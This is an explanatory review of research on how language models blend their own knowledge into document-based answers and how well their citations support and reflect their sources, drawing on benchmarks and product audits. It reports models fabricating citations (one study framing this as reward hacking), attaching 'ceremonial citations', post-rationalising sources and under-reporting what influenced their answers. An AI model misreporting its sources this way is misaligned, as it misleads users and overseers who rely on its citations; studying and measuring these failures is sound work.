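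Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, scored how clearly newer models separate a document's content from what they add themselves. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, realistic tasks with documents containing a false claim. The same claim appeared in a casual post, an encyclopedia-style article or a formal paper. The models separated their own content from the document's less clearly as the documents became more formal. Luo and colleagues suggest that a short post is easier to keep separate from what the model adds. The result is discouraging for the most common uses, which involve formal documents such as company handbooks and contracts.

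The models also warned readers less often when the false claim was more plausible, flagging nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers are least likely to catch alone. But these were cases where a document conflicted with the model's knowledge, not cases where the model had filled a gap.

### How much the models add

Tao and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure how much models add from their own knowledge. They had GPT-4o break 200 Wikipedia articles into single-fact sentences, then gave nine models up to 50 of these sentences at a time as context and had them write about the article's topic. They used 20 context sizes for each article, which made 4,000 pairs of topic and context. An entailment program then checked which sentences in the models' answers followed from the context.

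The table shows the share of sentences that did not follow from the context.

| Model | 10 facts supplied | 30 facts | 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Phi-3 (a small Microsoft model) | 76% | 58% | 51% |
| Average of all nine | 44% | 33% | 33% |

The share of material the models added stopped falling at about a third, so they weren't adding it only because they had too little to write about. None of them used all the facts they were given. When the context was longer, GPT-4o drew mostly on the first quarter of it and left out much of the rest, while still adding facts of its own.

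Tao and colleagues' often-quoted finding that about 30% of an answer comes from the model's own knowledge is based on a prompt that did not forbid outside knowledge. It read "With this information, tell me about" followed by the topic, which a model could reasonably take as an invitation to write everything it knew. When they tried "Using the provided context only" on 20 of the topics, the models added very little, though they show this in graphs and give no figure. The 30% finding is therefore weak evidence about applications that restrict the model to its sources. It is also somewhat uncertain, because the method counted every sentence that failed the entailment check as the model's own knowledge, even if the model had misread the context.

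*Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2025) seems to find that longer contexts make models rely more on their own knowledge. The researchers chose questions that a model always answered the same way from memory, then supplied a passage with a different answer, surrounded by varying amounts of irrelevant text. As the irrelevant text grew longer, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer less often and the remembered one more often.

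The two studies are compatible because Tao and colleagues lengthened the context with useful facts, while Fu and colleagues added text unrelated to the question, which probably made the relevant passage harder to find. This gives developers a reason to retrieve a few relevant passages instead of putting the whole handbook into the prompt. But Fu and colleagues tested two small models on short answers that came either from the passage or from memory, so their experiment didn't measure blending directly.

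Neither study has an obvious follow-up on the newest models. Mohammadi's results are the closest, and they suggest that a recent model can still blend a lot of its own knowledge into answers by default and stop almost completely when told to.

### An audit of NotebookLM, ChatGPT and Gemini

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three widely used products on the kind of document search that reporters do. The researchers collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They put five queries to each tool, ranging from a broad question about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. They ran each query with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which accepted at most 100. One researcher checked all 40 responses sentence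 by sentence.

| Tool | Responses with at least one unsupported statement | Average number in those responses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 |

Of the 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained an unsupported statement. The researchers rated half of these statements as moderately serious and another 14% as alarming. In one of the alarming cases, ChatGPT presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that was not in the document it cited.

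Most of the errors were additions to real content. The tools described documents in ways the text didn't support, such as saying an article was "written for a general audience". The model supplies this background itself, but it reads like an observation drawn from the document. The tools also dropped attributions, so that a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Like Mohammadi's models, they made claims stronger than the source did. A reporter who checked only names and dates would miss both kinds of error. Outright invention was less common, but several responses contained made-up quotations.

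One query asked the tools to compare a Supreme Court ruling with a Washington Post article about the same case. ChatGPT and Gemini made unsupported statements in their answers no matter how many documents they had. To compare two documents, a model must write sentences that neither contains, which gives it many chances to connect the two incorrectly.

Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower rate to its built-in citations and advise newsrooms to prefer tools that enforce them. That may be right, but the audit can't show it, because the products also differ in their models and document handling. The numbers are also small enough that, if all three tools were equally reliable, NotebookLM would still do this well or better about 7% of the time. Hagar and colleagues describe the results as directional.

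None of the five queries included an instruction to avoid outside knowledge, and the broadest one didn't mention the documents. The audit therefore shows what journalists can expect from ordinary questions, but not how many of these errors an instruction to use only the documents would have prevented.

### Forbidding additions or labelling them

A developer can respond to blending by forbidding additions, as the source restriction and the outside-knowledge ban do, or by allowing them under a label such as "not in the documents". With a label, the answer to the employee might end with "Many employers set a limit of five days, but your documents don't give one."

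Forbidding is simple, and Mohammadi's results suggest that it works well against gap-filling. Its cost depends on how much the sources leave out. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, measured this on 1,500 medical questions. They split each question into smaller ones, had a model answer those separately, and combined the results. One prompt allowed only the retrieved evidence and told the model to return "NO_ANSWER" without it. Another let the model mix the evidence with its own knowledge, and a third supplied no evidence. These are the F1 scores on the more complex questions:

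| Model | Evidence only | Evidence and own knowledge | Own knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.176 | 0.357 | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.089 | 0.161 | 0.127 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.226 | 0.306 | 0.306 |

All three models scored higher when they could add their own knowledge to the evidence, and Gemini's score doubled. But these mixed answers scored barely higher than answers given without any evidence, and Llama's scored no higher. Much of the drop under the evidence-only prompt probably came from excluding the models' own medical knowledge, which a hospital may not want in an answer that appears to come from its guidelines. The scoring also gives no credit for declining to answer, even where the evidence was missing.

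Letting a model use both the documents and its own knowledge doesn't guarantee the better answer. Asked for the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" without documents and declined to answer with the evidence-only prompt. When it could use both, it answered "Bosnian".

Some questions can only be answered by combining the sources with the model's own knowledge. Fu and colleagues asked models for the favourite thing of the person who wrote a certain book. The supplied text gave the author's favourite thing but didn't mention the book, so the model had to identify the author from its own knowledge. With three distracting facts in the text, Qwen2.5 72B scored about 98% and Llama 3.1 70B about 72%. A model strictly forbidden to use its own knowledge should decline this question, although a user would surely prefer "The documents don't name the author,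 but I believe it was [name]", followed by the answer.

Published prompts already use versions of the label. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers that if a draft has little support in the sources, the model should use "placeholders or clearly labeled assumptions" instead of unsupported specifics. In the leave example, a placeholder would read "up to [number] days", so the employee would not mistake an unsupported number for a rule.

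The prompt in *MemStrata* (2026), a system that answers questions about past conversations, is more selective. For one category of question, it allows general knowledge but requires personal facts, preferences and dates to come from the conversation. It also includes an instruction to distinguish inferences from explicit facts. A handbook assistant could similarly use its own knowledge to explain what "carry over" usually means, and label the explanation as general knowledge, but take every number and condition from the handbook. This seems better than a labelled guess at the limit, because an employee who reads "many employers set a limit of five days" may well plan around five days despite the label.

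Neither remedy deals with all four forms of blending. A model can label added facts and background because they are separate statements. When it strengthens a claim by dropping a qualifier, there is no separate statement to label, and the model may not treat the change as an addition. An instruction to preserve words such as "most", "may" and "according to" would address strengthening more directly, but none of these studies tested one.

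### Whether models label their additions correctly

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Such a test would give models sources that answer only part of a question, let them add labelled information from their own knowledge, and check every claim in the answers against the sources and labels.

The nearest evidence is encouraging but limited. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open models a factual question and a one-sentence document, then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. When asked for the capital of France, for example, a model was expected to credit the document if it said the capital was Paris, and its own knowledge if the document was about Canada. In most conditions, models gave both the expected answer and the expected source in 92% to 100% of runs. The exception was OLMo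 3 7B with irrelevant documents, which scored 81% to 82%, mostly because it sometimes refused to answer.

To see how the models produced these reports, the researchers waited until a model had answered, then removed the document from its stored internal states or swapped in a different one. The reported source never changed. They then copied in the states for the question and answer from a run that had used a different document. The report now matched that other run, even though the words of the question and answer were identical. So the models seem to rely on information they stored while answering, rather than checking the document again when asked for the source.

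Afendulev and colleagues can't tell whether this information records that the document contained the answer or that the model used it. Knowing whether the document contained the answer would be enough for a label reading "not in the documents". Scale is a harder problem, because these models labelled one short answer about one fact, whereas a document assistant would have to label individual claims within a paragraph, some of them only half supported. Afendulev and colleagues state that reliability in ordinary retrieval remains untested.

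In *GenProve* (2026), models tag each sentence of an answer as a quotation, a compression or an inference from the source. In longer answers, the tags sometimes stop matching the sentences they describe, and factual sentences sometimes have no tag. The scheme has no tag for outside knowledge, but the same errors would matter in a scheme that did.

A missing label would do more harm than an unnecessary one. If the model wrongly marks the 25 days as "not in the documents", the employee wastes a minute looking them up. If it leaves the five days unmarked, the answer may be more convincing than if the model never used labels, because a reader who has seen labels elsewhere will assume that everything unlabelled came from the handbook. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring either a source or the label on every claim, so that a program can flag any sentence with neither.

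## "Cite after each claim": whether the citations support the claims

A citation lets a reader check a claim without searching every document. This works only if the cited passage supports the claim, a property called *citation support*. Models usually cite correctly when one supplied passage contains the whole answer. They make more errors when a claim depends on several passages or when they have to cite exact words. Audits of search and news products find serious citation problems in a large share of answers.

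### What the instruction asks for

To follow the instruction, a model has to decide what counts as a claim, pick the source that supports each one and write a marker naming that source.

Deciding what counts as a claim is awkward because one sentence can contain several. "You get 25 days, and with a manager's approval you can carry over up to five" contains at least three. OpenAI's sample prompts avoid the problem by tying citations to larger pieces of text. One asks for a citation at the end of each supported sentence, or inside the sentence if it is long with several supported clauses. Another asks for citations at the end of each paragraph unless the paragraph is long. Paragraph-end citations look tidier, but the reader can't tell which sentences each one covers.

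The developer also has to choose a *citable unit*, the piece of text that gets its own label. It can be a whole document, a block such as a contract clause, or a range of lines. A line range shows the reader the exact words, but the model has to identify the correct first and last lines as well as the correct document. OpenAI prefers blocks. It also advises that the model generally write only the label and the application find and highlight the lines. Mixing the two tasks too early tends to cause formatting errors.

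In OpenAI's format, a citation marker consists of an opening character, the word "cite", a separator, the source's label, an optional line range and a closing character. If the model gets any of these wrong, the application may not be able to turn the marker into a link. OpenAI says unfamiliar formats cause the most trouble when the model is set to reason only briefly or when a hard task takes up most of its reasoning, but it gives no error rates for either case.

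Even the example in the instruction can cause errors. *OmniTrace* (2026) asked a model to cite moments in audio recordings. Of the 120 responses that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the prompt.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually score citations with two measures:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / all sentences

citation precision = citations that help support their sentence / all citations

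Suppose an employee who has taken 22 days of leave receives this four-sentence answer. Passage A gives the 25-day leave entitlement, and Passage B lets employees carry over unused leave with a manager's approval.

| Sentence | Cited | Fully supported? | Citations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| You get 25 days of leave a year. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| You can carry over unused leave with a manager's approval. | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
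| You could therefore ask your manager to carry over your remaining three days. | A, B | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The limit is five days. | B | No | 0 of 1 |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 0.75. Four of the five citations are needed, so precision is 0.80. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.77

Deleting the citation from the last sentence would raise precision to 1.00 and F1 to 0.86, although the unsupported limit would remain. The change would help the reader a little, because the sentence would no longer appear to have a source. But it also means a model can improve its score by citing less.

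*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) defines recall differently, as the share of the citations in an answer key that the system reproduced. A recall of 0.75 in that paper doesn't mean that three quarters of the sentences had support.

The checking method can matter as much as the definition. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that reading only the beginning of each cited passage inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. It also found that a checker tuned to catch 90% of easy mismatches, in which a claim was paired with the wrong passage from the same paper, caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled unsupported.

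### Types of citation error

Citations fail in at least five ways, which the table illustrates with the staff-leave example.

| Error | Example | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citation | "You get 25 days." | Nothing to check |
| Wrong passage | "You get 25 days [B]." | A rule about carrying leave over |
| Invented identifier | "You get 25 days [F]", when only A and B exist | A dead link, or no link |
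| Overstated source | "You can carry over unused leave [B]." | A condition that the answer left out |
| Partly covered sentence | "You can carry over up to five days with a manager's approval [B]." | The condition, but no limit |

A sentence that its citation only partly supports is probably the easiest error to overlook, because the citation seems to cover the model's addition too. Moving the citation to directly after the supported claim would help, as in "With a manager's approval you can carry over unused leave [B], up to five days." The five-day limit is still unsupported, but readers can now see that it has no citation.

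Invented identifiers are a particular risk when the application supplies no sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 12 versions of open models 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Some versions had only learned to predict text, and others had further training to follow instructions and please users. A third of the questions had no correct citation.

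Asking for citations made the further-trained versions fabricate them much more often and the text-prediction versions fabricate fewer, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. Longer answers did not explain all of it, because asking for citations still had a larger effect than asking for an answer of similar length. The size of that gap is uncertain: 28.4 points with corrected scoring and 12.6 with the scoring planned in advance. Naboulsi's models had up to 72 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently. Still, a developer should avoid sending "cite after each claim" when a search returns no passages.

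### Tests with the sources supplied

ALCE, a benchmark Gao and colleagues published in 2023, was an early standard for evaluating answers with in-text citations. It classified each citation as either supporting its sentence or not. Later benchmarks add harder questions and are designed to help explain why citations fail.

In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) distinguish bad citations from bad answers. For example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", no citation could support it. If it gives the right date but cites only the report of the coup, the answer is correct but the evidence is incomplete, because the document identifying Kinshasa as the capital is not cited.

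Each of 18 models received about 20 documents per question and was asked to cite them by number. The table shows how much of the necessary evidence some of the models cited, counting only the questions they answered correctly.

| Model | One document needed | Two to four documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8% | 76.1% |
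| GPT-5 mini | 99.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87.0% |

All but the smallest models cited nearly perfectly when the answer needed one document. When it needed several, they cited too few or the wrong ones. They were best at citing the document containing the answer's words and often left out the documents for earlier steps, such as the one that identifies Kinshasa. In the same way, a staff assistant might tell the employee to ask about carrying over three days and cite only the rule on approval, without the passage that gives the 25 days.

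Finding the exact supporting words is harder than finding the document, as OpenAI's advice suggests. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, required two small open models to follow every claim with a document label and a word-for-word quotation. They compared three methods:

- The prompt alone asked for this format.
- A program restricted each next token, so that the model could only write a valid label and words that appear in the document.
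- A program replaced each inexact quotation with the closest matching text in the cited document.

These are the F1 scores for Qwen3 8B on three sets of questions. "Document" measures whether the model cited the right documents, and "quotation" whether it quoted the right part of them.

| Method | General knowledge: document | Quotation | Biomedical: document | Quotation | Expert questions: document | Quotation |
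|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 33.9 | 12.8 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 56.4 | 5.6 |
| Restricted tokens | 74.6 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 17.4 | 65.8 | 27.2 |
| Corrected quotations | 81.0 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 24.2 | 53.9 | 28.4 |

The prompt alone gave very poor quotation scores. Both programs raised them several times over, but on the biomedical questions they also made the choice of document worse. The gains on the general-knowledge questions may have been so large because those questions came with fewer than two documents on average, compared with five for the biomedical ones. The position of a document also seemed to matter, since 81.8% of the citations on biomedical questions went to the first two of the five documents.

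Images and video are even harder to cite. In *MMLONGCITE*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on long collections of images, pages and video frames. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3 for correct answers about videos and 71.8 for its citations (F1). ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro scored 82.9 for correctness, but its citation recall was only 46.3. Someone who checked only whether the answers were correct would miss this weakness, as would a user who already knew the answer.

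### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can write its citations along with the answer, or a second step can add them to a finished draft. Saxena and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. They report *coverage*, the share of the answer key's citations that appear in the response, and *correctness*, which combines precision with their version of recall. These are the results for the most elaborate systems of each kind.

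| Dataset | While writing: coverage | While writing: correctness | Afterwards: coverage | Afterwards: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (single factual claims) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

Adding citations after writing the answer did better than citing while writing on ALCE, and about equally well on scientific papers. For single claims, the choice depends on whether missing citations or wrong ones would do more harm. Human raters found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited while writing. They also found fabricated citations or citations to documents outside the collection in 37% of answers cited afterwards and 41% of those cited while writing, so neither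 approach was reliable with a model this small.

Timing is only part of the explanation. On ALCE, the system that cited afterwards also searched for evidence repeatedly and checked its citations, and a similar check might have helped the other system. Search made a larger difference than timing in some tests. On FEVER, adding a search step to citing while writing raised correctness from 27% to 77%.

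Yeginbergen and colleagues also tried writing an answer first and then searching the supplied documents for the closest sentences. This scored 75.1 for finding the right quotation on the general-knowledge questions, better than any of their three methods, but only 16.8 on the biomedical questions. A sentence can closely resemble a claim without supporting it, for example if it names the same drug but reports a different effect.

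### Whether asking for citations changes the answer

There is little evidence on whether asking for citations makes answers more or less accurate, and the results are mixed. It might improve accuracy because the model has to look for evidence, or reduce it because the model has more to write and more rules to follow.

In Yeginbergen and colleagues' tests, biomedical answers improved when the prompt asked for citations. Scores for short factual answers, which measure word overlap with a reference answer, rose from 36.7 to 42.2, and the score for yes/no questions rose from 38.6 to 81.8. But the models usually left out citations on yes/no questions, so most of that gain must have another cause, perhaps something else in the prompt. On the expert questions, the yes/no score rose from 49.0 to 60.7 with the prompt alone but fell to 38.5 with restricted tokens, and summary scores barely changed.

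Strict formats can also leave questions unanswered. Both programs that enforced the format gave the model up to three more attempts, then returned "Cannot answer using provided documents." On the general-knowledge questions, they returned this message about 40% of the time. Some of the documents for these questions had no explicit evidence to quote, so declining may have been right, but a user would get no answer even where the model could have inferred one.

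*OmniTrace* found that asking the model for a citation after each sentence lowered its accuracy on video questions. The model also often failed to comply, citing a valid source in 82% of responses about documents but only 31% of those about videos.

More citations don't necessarily mean better answers either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots that were instructed to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often (84.7%) and was right 93.7% of the time. With only six models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship between citing and accuracy.

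Search products already cite by default, so asking for citations may add little. *Sources of Truth* (2026) added "List your Sources." to questions about mental health. The average number of citations rose from 27.3 to 37.2 in ChatGPT, but only from 9.2 to 10.3 in Perplexity, and it fell slightly in Google's AI Overview.

### Retrieval faults and citation faults

In most of the tests above, the researchers supplied the documents. A search product finds its own, so the search can also cause a bad citation. In a *retrieval fault*, the search misses the right source or returns an outdated or unsuitable one. In a *citation fault*, the model has a suitable source but misreports it, omits it or attaches the wrong label.

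Citation recall and precision don't reveal retrieval faults. If the search returns last year's handbook and the model cites it accurately, the citation scores perfectly on both measures. A better citation instruction can't fix this kind of fault either. To check whether the search or the model is at fault, a developer can put the correct passage into the prompt by hand and ask again. If the answer and citation are now right, the search was at fault.

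Audits of finished products can rarely make this check, because outsiders don't see what the search returned. Their error rates often combine both faults.

### Audits of AI search

The best-known audit, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, mainly tests retrieval. In February 2025, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave each of eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results.

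The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 worst, with 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and expressed doubt only 15 times. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited URLs that led to error pages, sometimes even when it had identified the right article. But the audit didn't require the tools to make claims from the articles, so it doesn't show how often a cited page supports a claim.

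*DeepTRACE* (2025) directly checked whether sources supported the claims, including in "deep research" products, which run many searches and write a long report. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Perplexity's deep research mode did worst, with 97.5% of its statements unsupported by its own sources. Some systems also listed many links that they never cited, which made their answers look better supported than they were.

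*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the newer audits, separates the choice of source from how the answer represents it. The researchers put 11,200 real questions from 28 online communities to ten search models from five companies. They then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini compare 761,495 citing sentences with them. The prompt didn't say how to cite, so the results reflect the products' defaults.

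Overall, 30.6% of the citations seriously distorted the cited page or had no basis in it, and 27.1% pointed to an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The two problems often affected different models. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations, but only 8.0% of its sources were unsuitable. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 12.3% and 30.1%. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on which problem an audit measures.

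The figures are less exact than the size of the sample suggests. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the cited pages, and some downloaded copies may have differed from the text the model received. For some models, up to 15.5% of citations led to pages that no longer existed, which can happen even when the model copied the address correctly. The judge did agree well with people on 200 samples for each measure.

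Longer answers expose the reader to more errors. Claude Sonnet misrepresented its source in only 13.1% of citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such error.

### News answers

For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 questions about the news. They tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each question began with a mild source restriction, such as "Use DW sources where possible."

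The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. Gemini had them in 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. These problems include missing sources and vague references without a link, both found mainly in Gemini's answers, so the 31% doesn't measure how often citations contradicted the answers.

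The examples cover most of the errors in the staff-leave table. ChatGPT cited two sources for an answer about China's exports, but many of the figures in the answer were in neither source. Three of the assistants produced convincing links to pages that had never existed. For a question about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine sources from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting the claims.

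Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations. For example, a union leader told the BBC that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions". The meaning is close, but those words don't appear in the cited article.

Some failures came from retrieval, as when assistants told users that a broadcaster had not covered a story when it had. In the BBC's own two rounds of testing, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the first round used paid versions of some products and the second used their free versions.

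### Legal research tools

Legal research tools search a database of cases before they answer, which should make invented cases less likely. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial tools of this kind. Naboulsi lists the figure among rates of fabricated citations, but the study used a broader measure, which counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

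A real case can therefore be as misleading as an invented one. A lawyer who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, but has to read the judgment to find out that a real case doesn't support the claim.

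## Whether the cited source produced the claim

*Citation use* means that the cited source influenced the model when it wrote the claim. Readers tend to assume this when an answer cites Passage A for the 25 days of leave. But a source can support a claim even if the model didn't use it. For example, the model might write "25 days" from its own knowledge and then cite Passage A because it agrees.

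In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term *post-rationalisation* for when a model answers from what it already knows and then cites a document that seems to fit. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One document gives the answer, Berlin, and another only praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already knows the answer might cite either. If it cites the first, its output is identical to that of a model that got the answer from that document. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

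### Testing the staff-leave answer

Since the output looks the same either way, testers have to change the passages and see what happens. Suppose the assistant replies "You get 25 days of leave a year [A]." A test could run as follows:

1. Ask the same question again with nothing changed. If the answer or citation varies, chance alone can change it, and the tester needs many runs of each version.
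2. Change 25 to 28 everywhere in the passages, including headings.
3. Ask again and compare the figure and the citation with the original ones.

| Answer after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "28 days [A]" | The passage produced the figure |
| "25 days [A]" | The model's own knowledge produced it, and the citation is now wrong |
| "28 days [A], but this may be an error" | The model used the passage and noticed a conflict |
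| "30 days [A]" | Unclear |

Deleting Passage A is simpler but less informative. If the model still answers 25, it can produce the figure without the passage, but it may have taken the figure from the passage the first time. If another passage also gives the figure, deleting A may not change the answer. Abbas and colleagues found that measuring the effect of deleting single passages was only a little better than chance at identifying claims the model made from memory. They suggest that deletion, unlike changing 25 to 28, doesn't make the model choose between two values.

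Another test moves words between passages. The tester adds "25 days of leave" to the end of Passage B, leaves Passage A alone, and checks whether the citation switches to B. The control is the same prompt without the added words:

effect of the added words = share citing B with them − share citing B without them

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues used this last test on Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases from its answers to Natural Questions, such as "Emperor penguin", added each to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and they counted how often the model now cited the altered document for it.

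Planted phrases attracted a citation 12% of the time when the altered document was on an unrelated subject, 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These figures don't show how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful, though Wallat and colleagues' summary, that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, is easy to read that way. They tested only one model and ran no control.

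Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They used Qwen2.5 7B and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Each model received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then took four consecutive words from one of the answer's cited sentences and added them to a passage the answer had not cited.

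In one case, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, Qwen gave the same answer but cited the summary instead. The table shows how often citations moved in this way.

| Questions | Source of passages | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
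|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put Qwen's rate on the Wikipedia-based questions at roughly one citation in seven. That fits two of the three sets, but the combined rate is closer to one in eight. The control rate is zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the original answer did not cite that passage for that claim.

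The control mattered more when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Between 79% and 90% of Qwen's new answers cited that passage somewhere, but all of them had cited it without the planted words too. When they counted only citations for the claim itself, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning did not make the citations more faithful. The reward depended on the final answer, so an agent was not penalized for citing the wrong passage. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's rate on RAGTruth, which was three points worse than Qwen's. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also prevented the agents from running their own searches, which they normally do.

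Khan and Bhuyan point out another possible reading of their results. The planted words really are in the passage, so a model told to answer from the passages might be obeying when it cites that passage. This reading isn't convincing for the cartoon, since "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't support the claim. It is more plausible for Passage B with "25 days of leave" added. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often each reading applies.

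Even if every moved citation was a mistake, the test shows only how a model chooses what to cite. It doesn't show where the claim came from, because the article about Ledger was still in the prompt and may well have produced the answer both times. The one-in-seven figure is best read as the share of citations that four misplaced words could move.

### Changing the fact itself

Abbas and colleagues tested where claims came from by changing dates and other numbers in the passages, as in the 28-day example. The share of claims that came from the model's own knowledge rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. It was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

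These rates depend on how far the researchers moved a date. For Qwen 14B, the rate was 8.5% when they moved it by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model arguably should reject an absurd date, so the smaller changes give a fairer estimate. An early version of the test also left the original dates in passage titles, such as "2016 Summer Olympics", where the model could read them. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

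A model is more likely to ignore the passage when it can produce the answer without it. Qwen 7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, and it still gave its own value for 13.2% of them after the change. For the other 205, the rate was 2.9%.

Programs that check citation support did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had produced from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explains why a support check can't detect the problem in an ordinary answer, but it doesn't fully explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original values from the cited passages, which therefore no longer supported the claims. A good checker should have detected this, so part of the failure must lie with the checkers.

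Asking the model what it relied on is not a dependable alternative. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had eleven leading models end each answer by naming any supplied information it depended on. When that information was a user's suggested answer, they removed it and asked four more times. They counted the suggestion as having influenced the model if the model gave the suggested answer at most once in those four attempts. Nine of the models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged them in 71% of cases, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

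Training on the results of such removals raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, where 0.50 is chance. Instructing a model to name only what had changed its answer helped much less.

### The internal components that produce citations

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the parts that decide whether to add a citation. They asked simple factual questions with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one, and told the model to cite only information from the document. They then copied pieces of the internal computation from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

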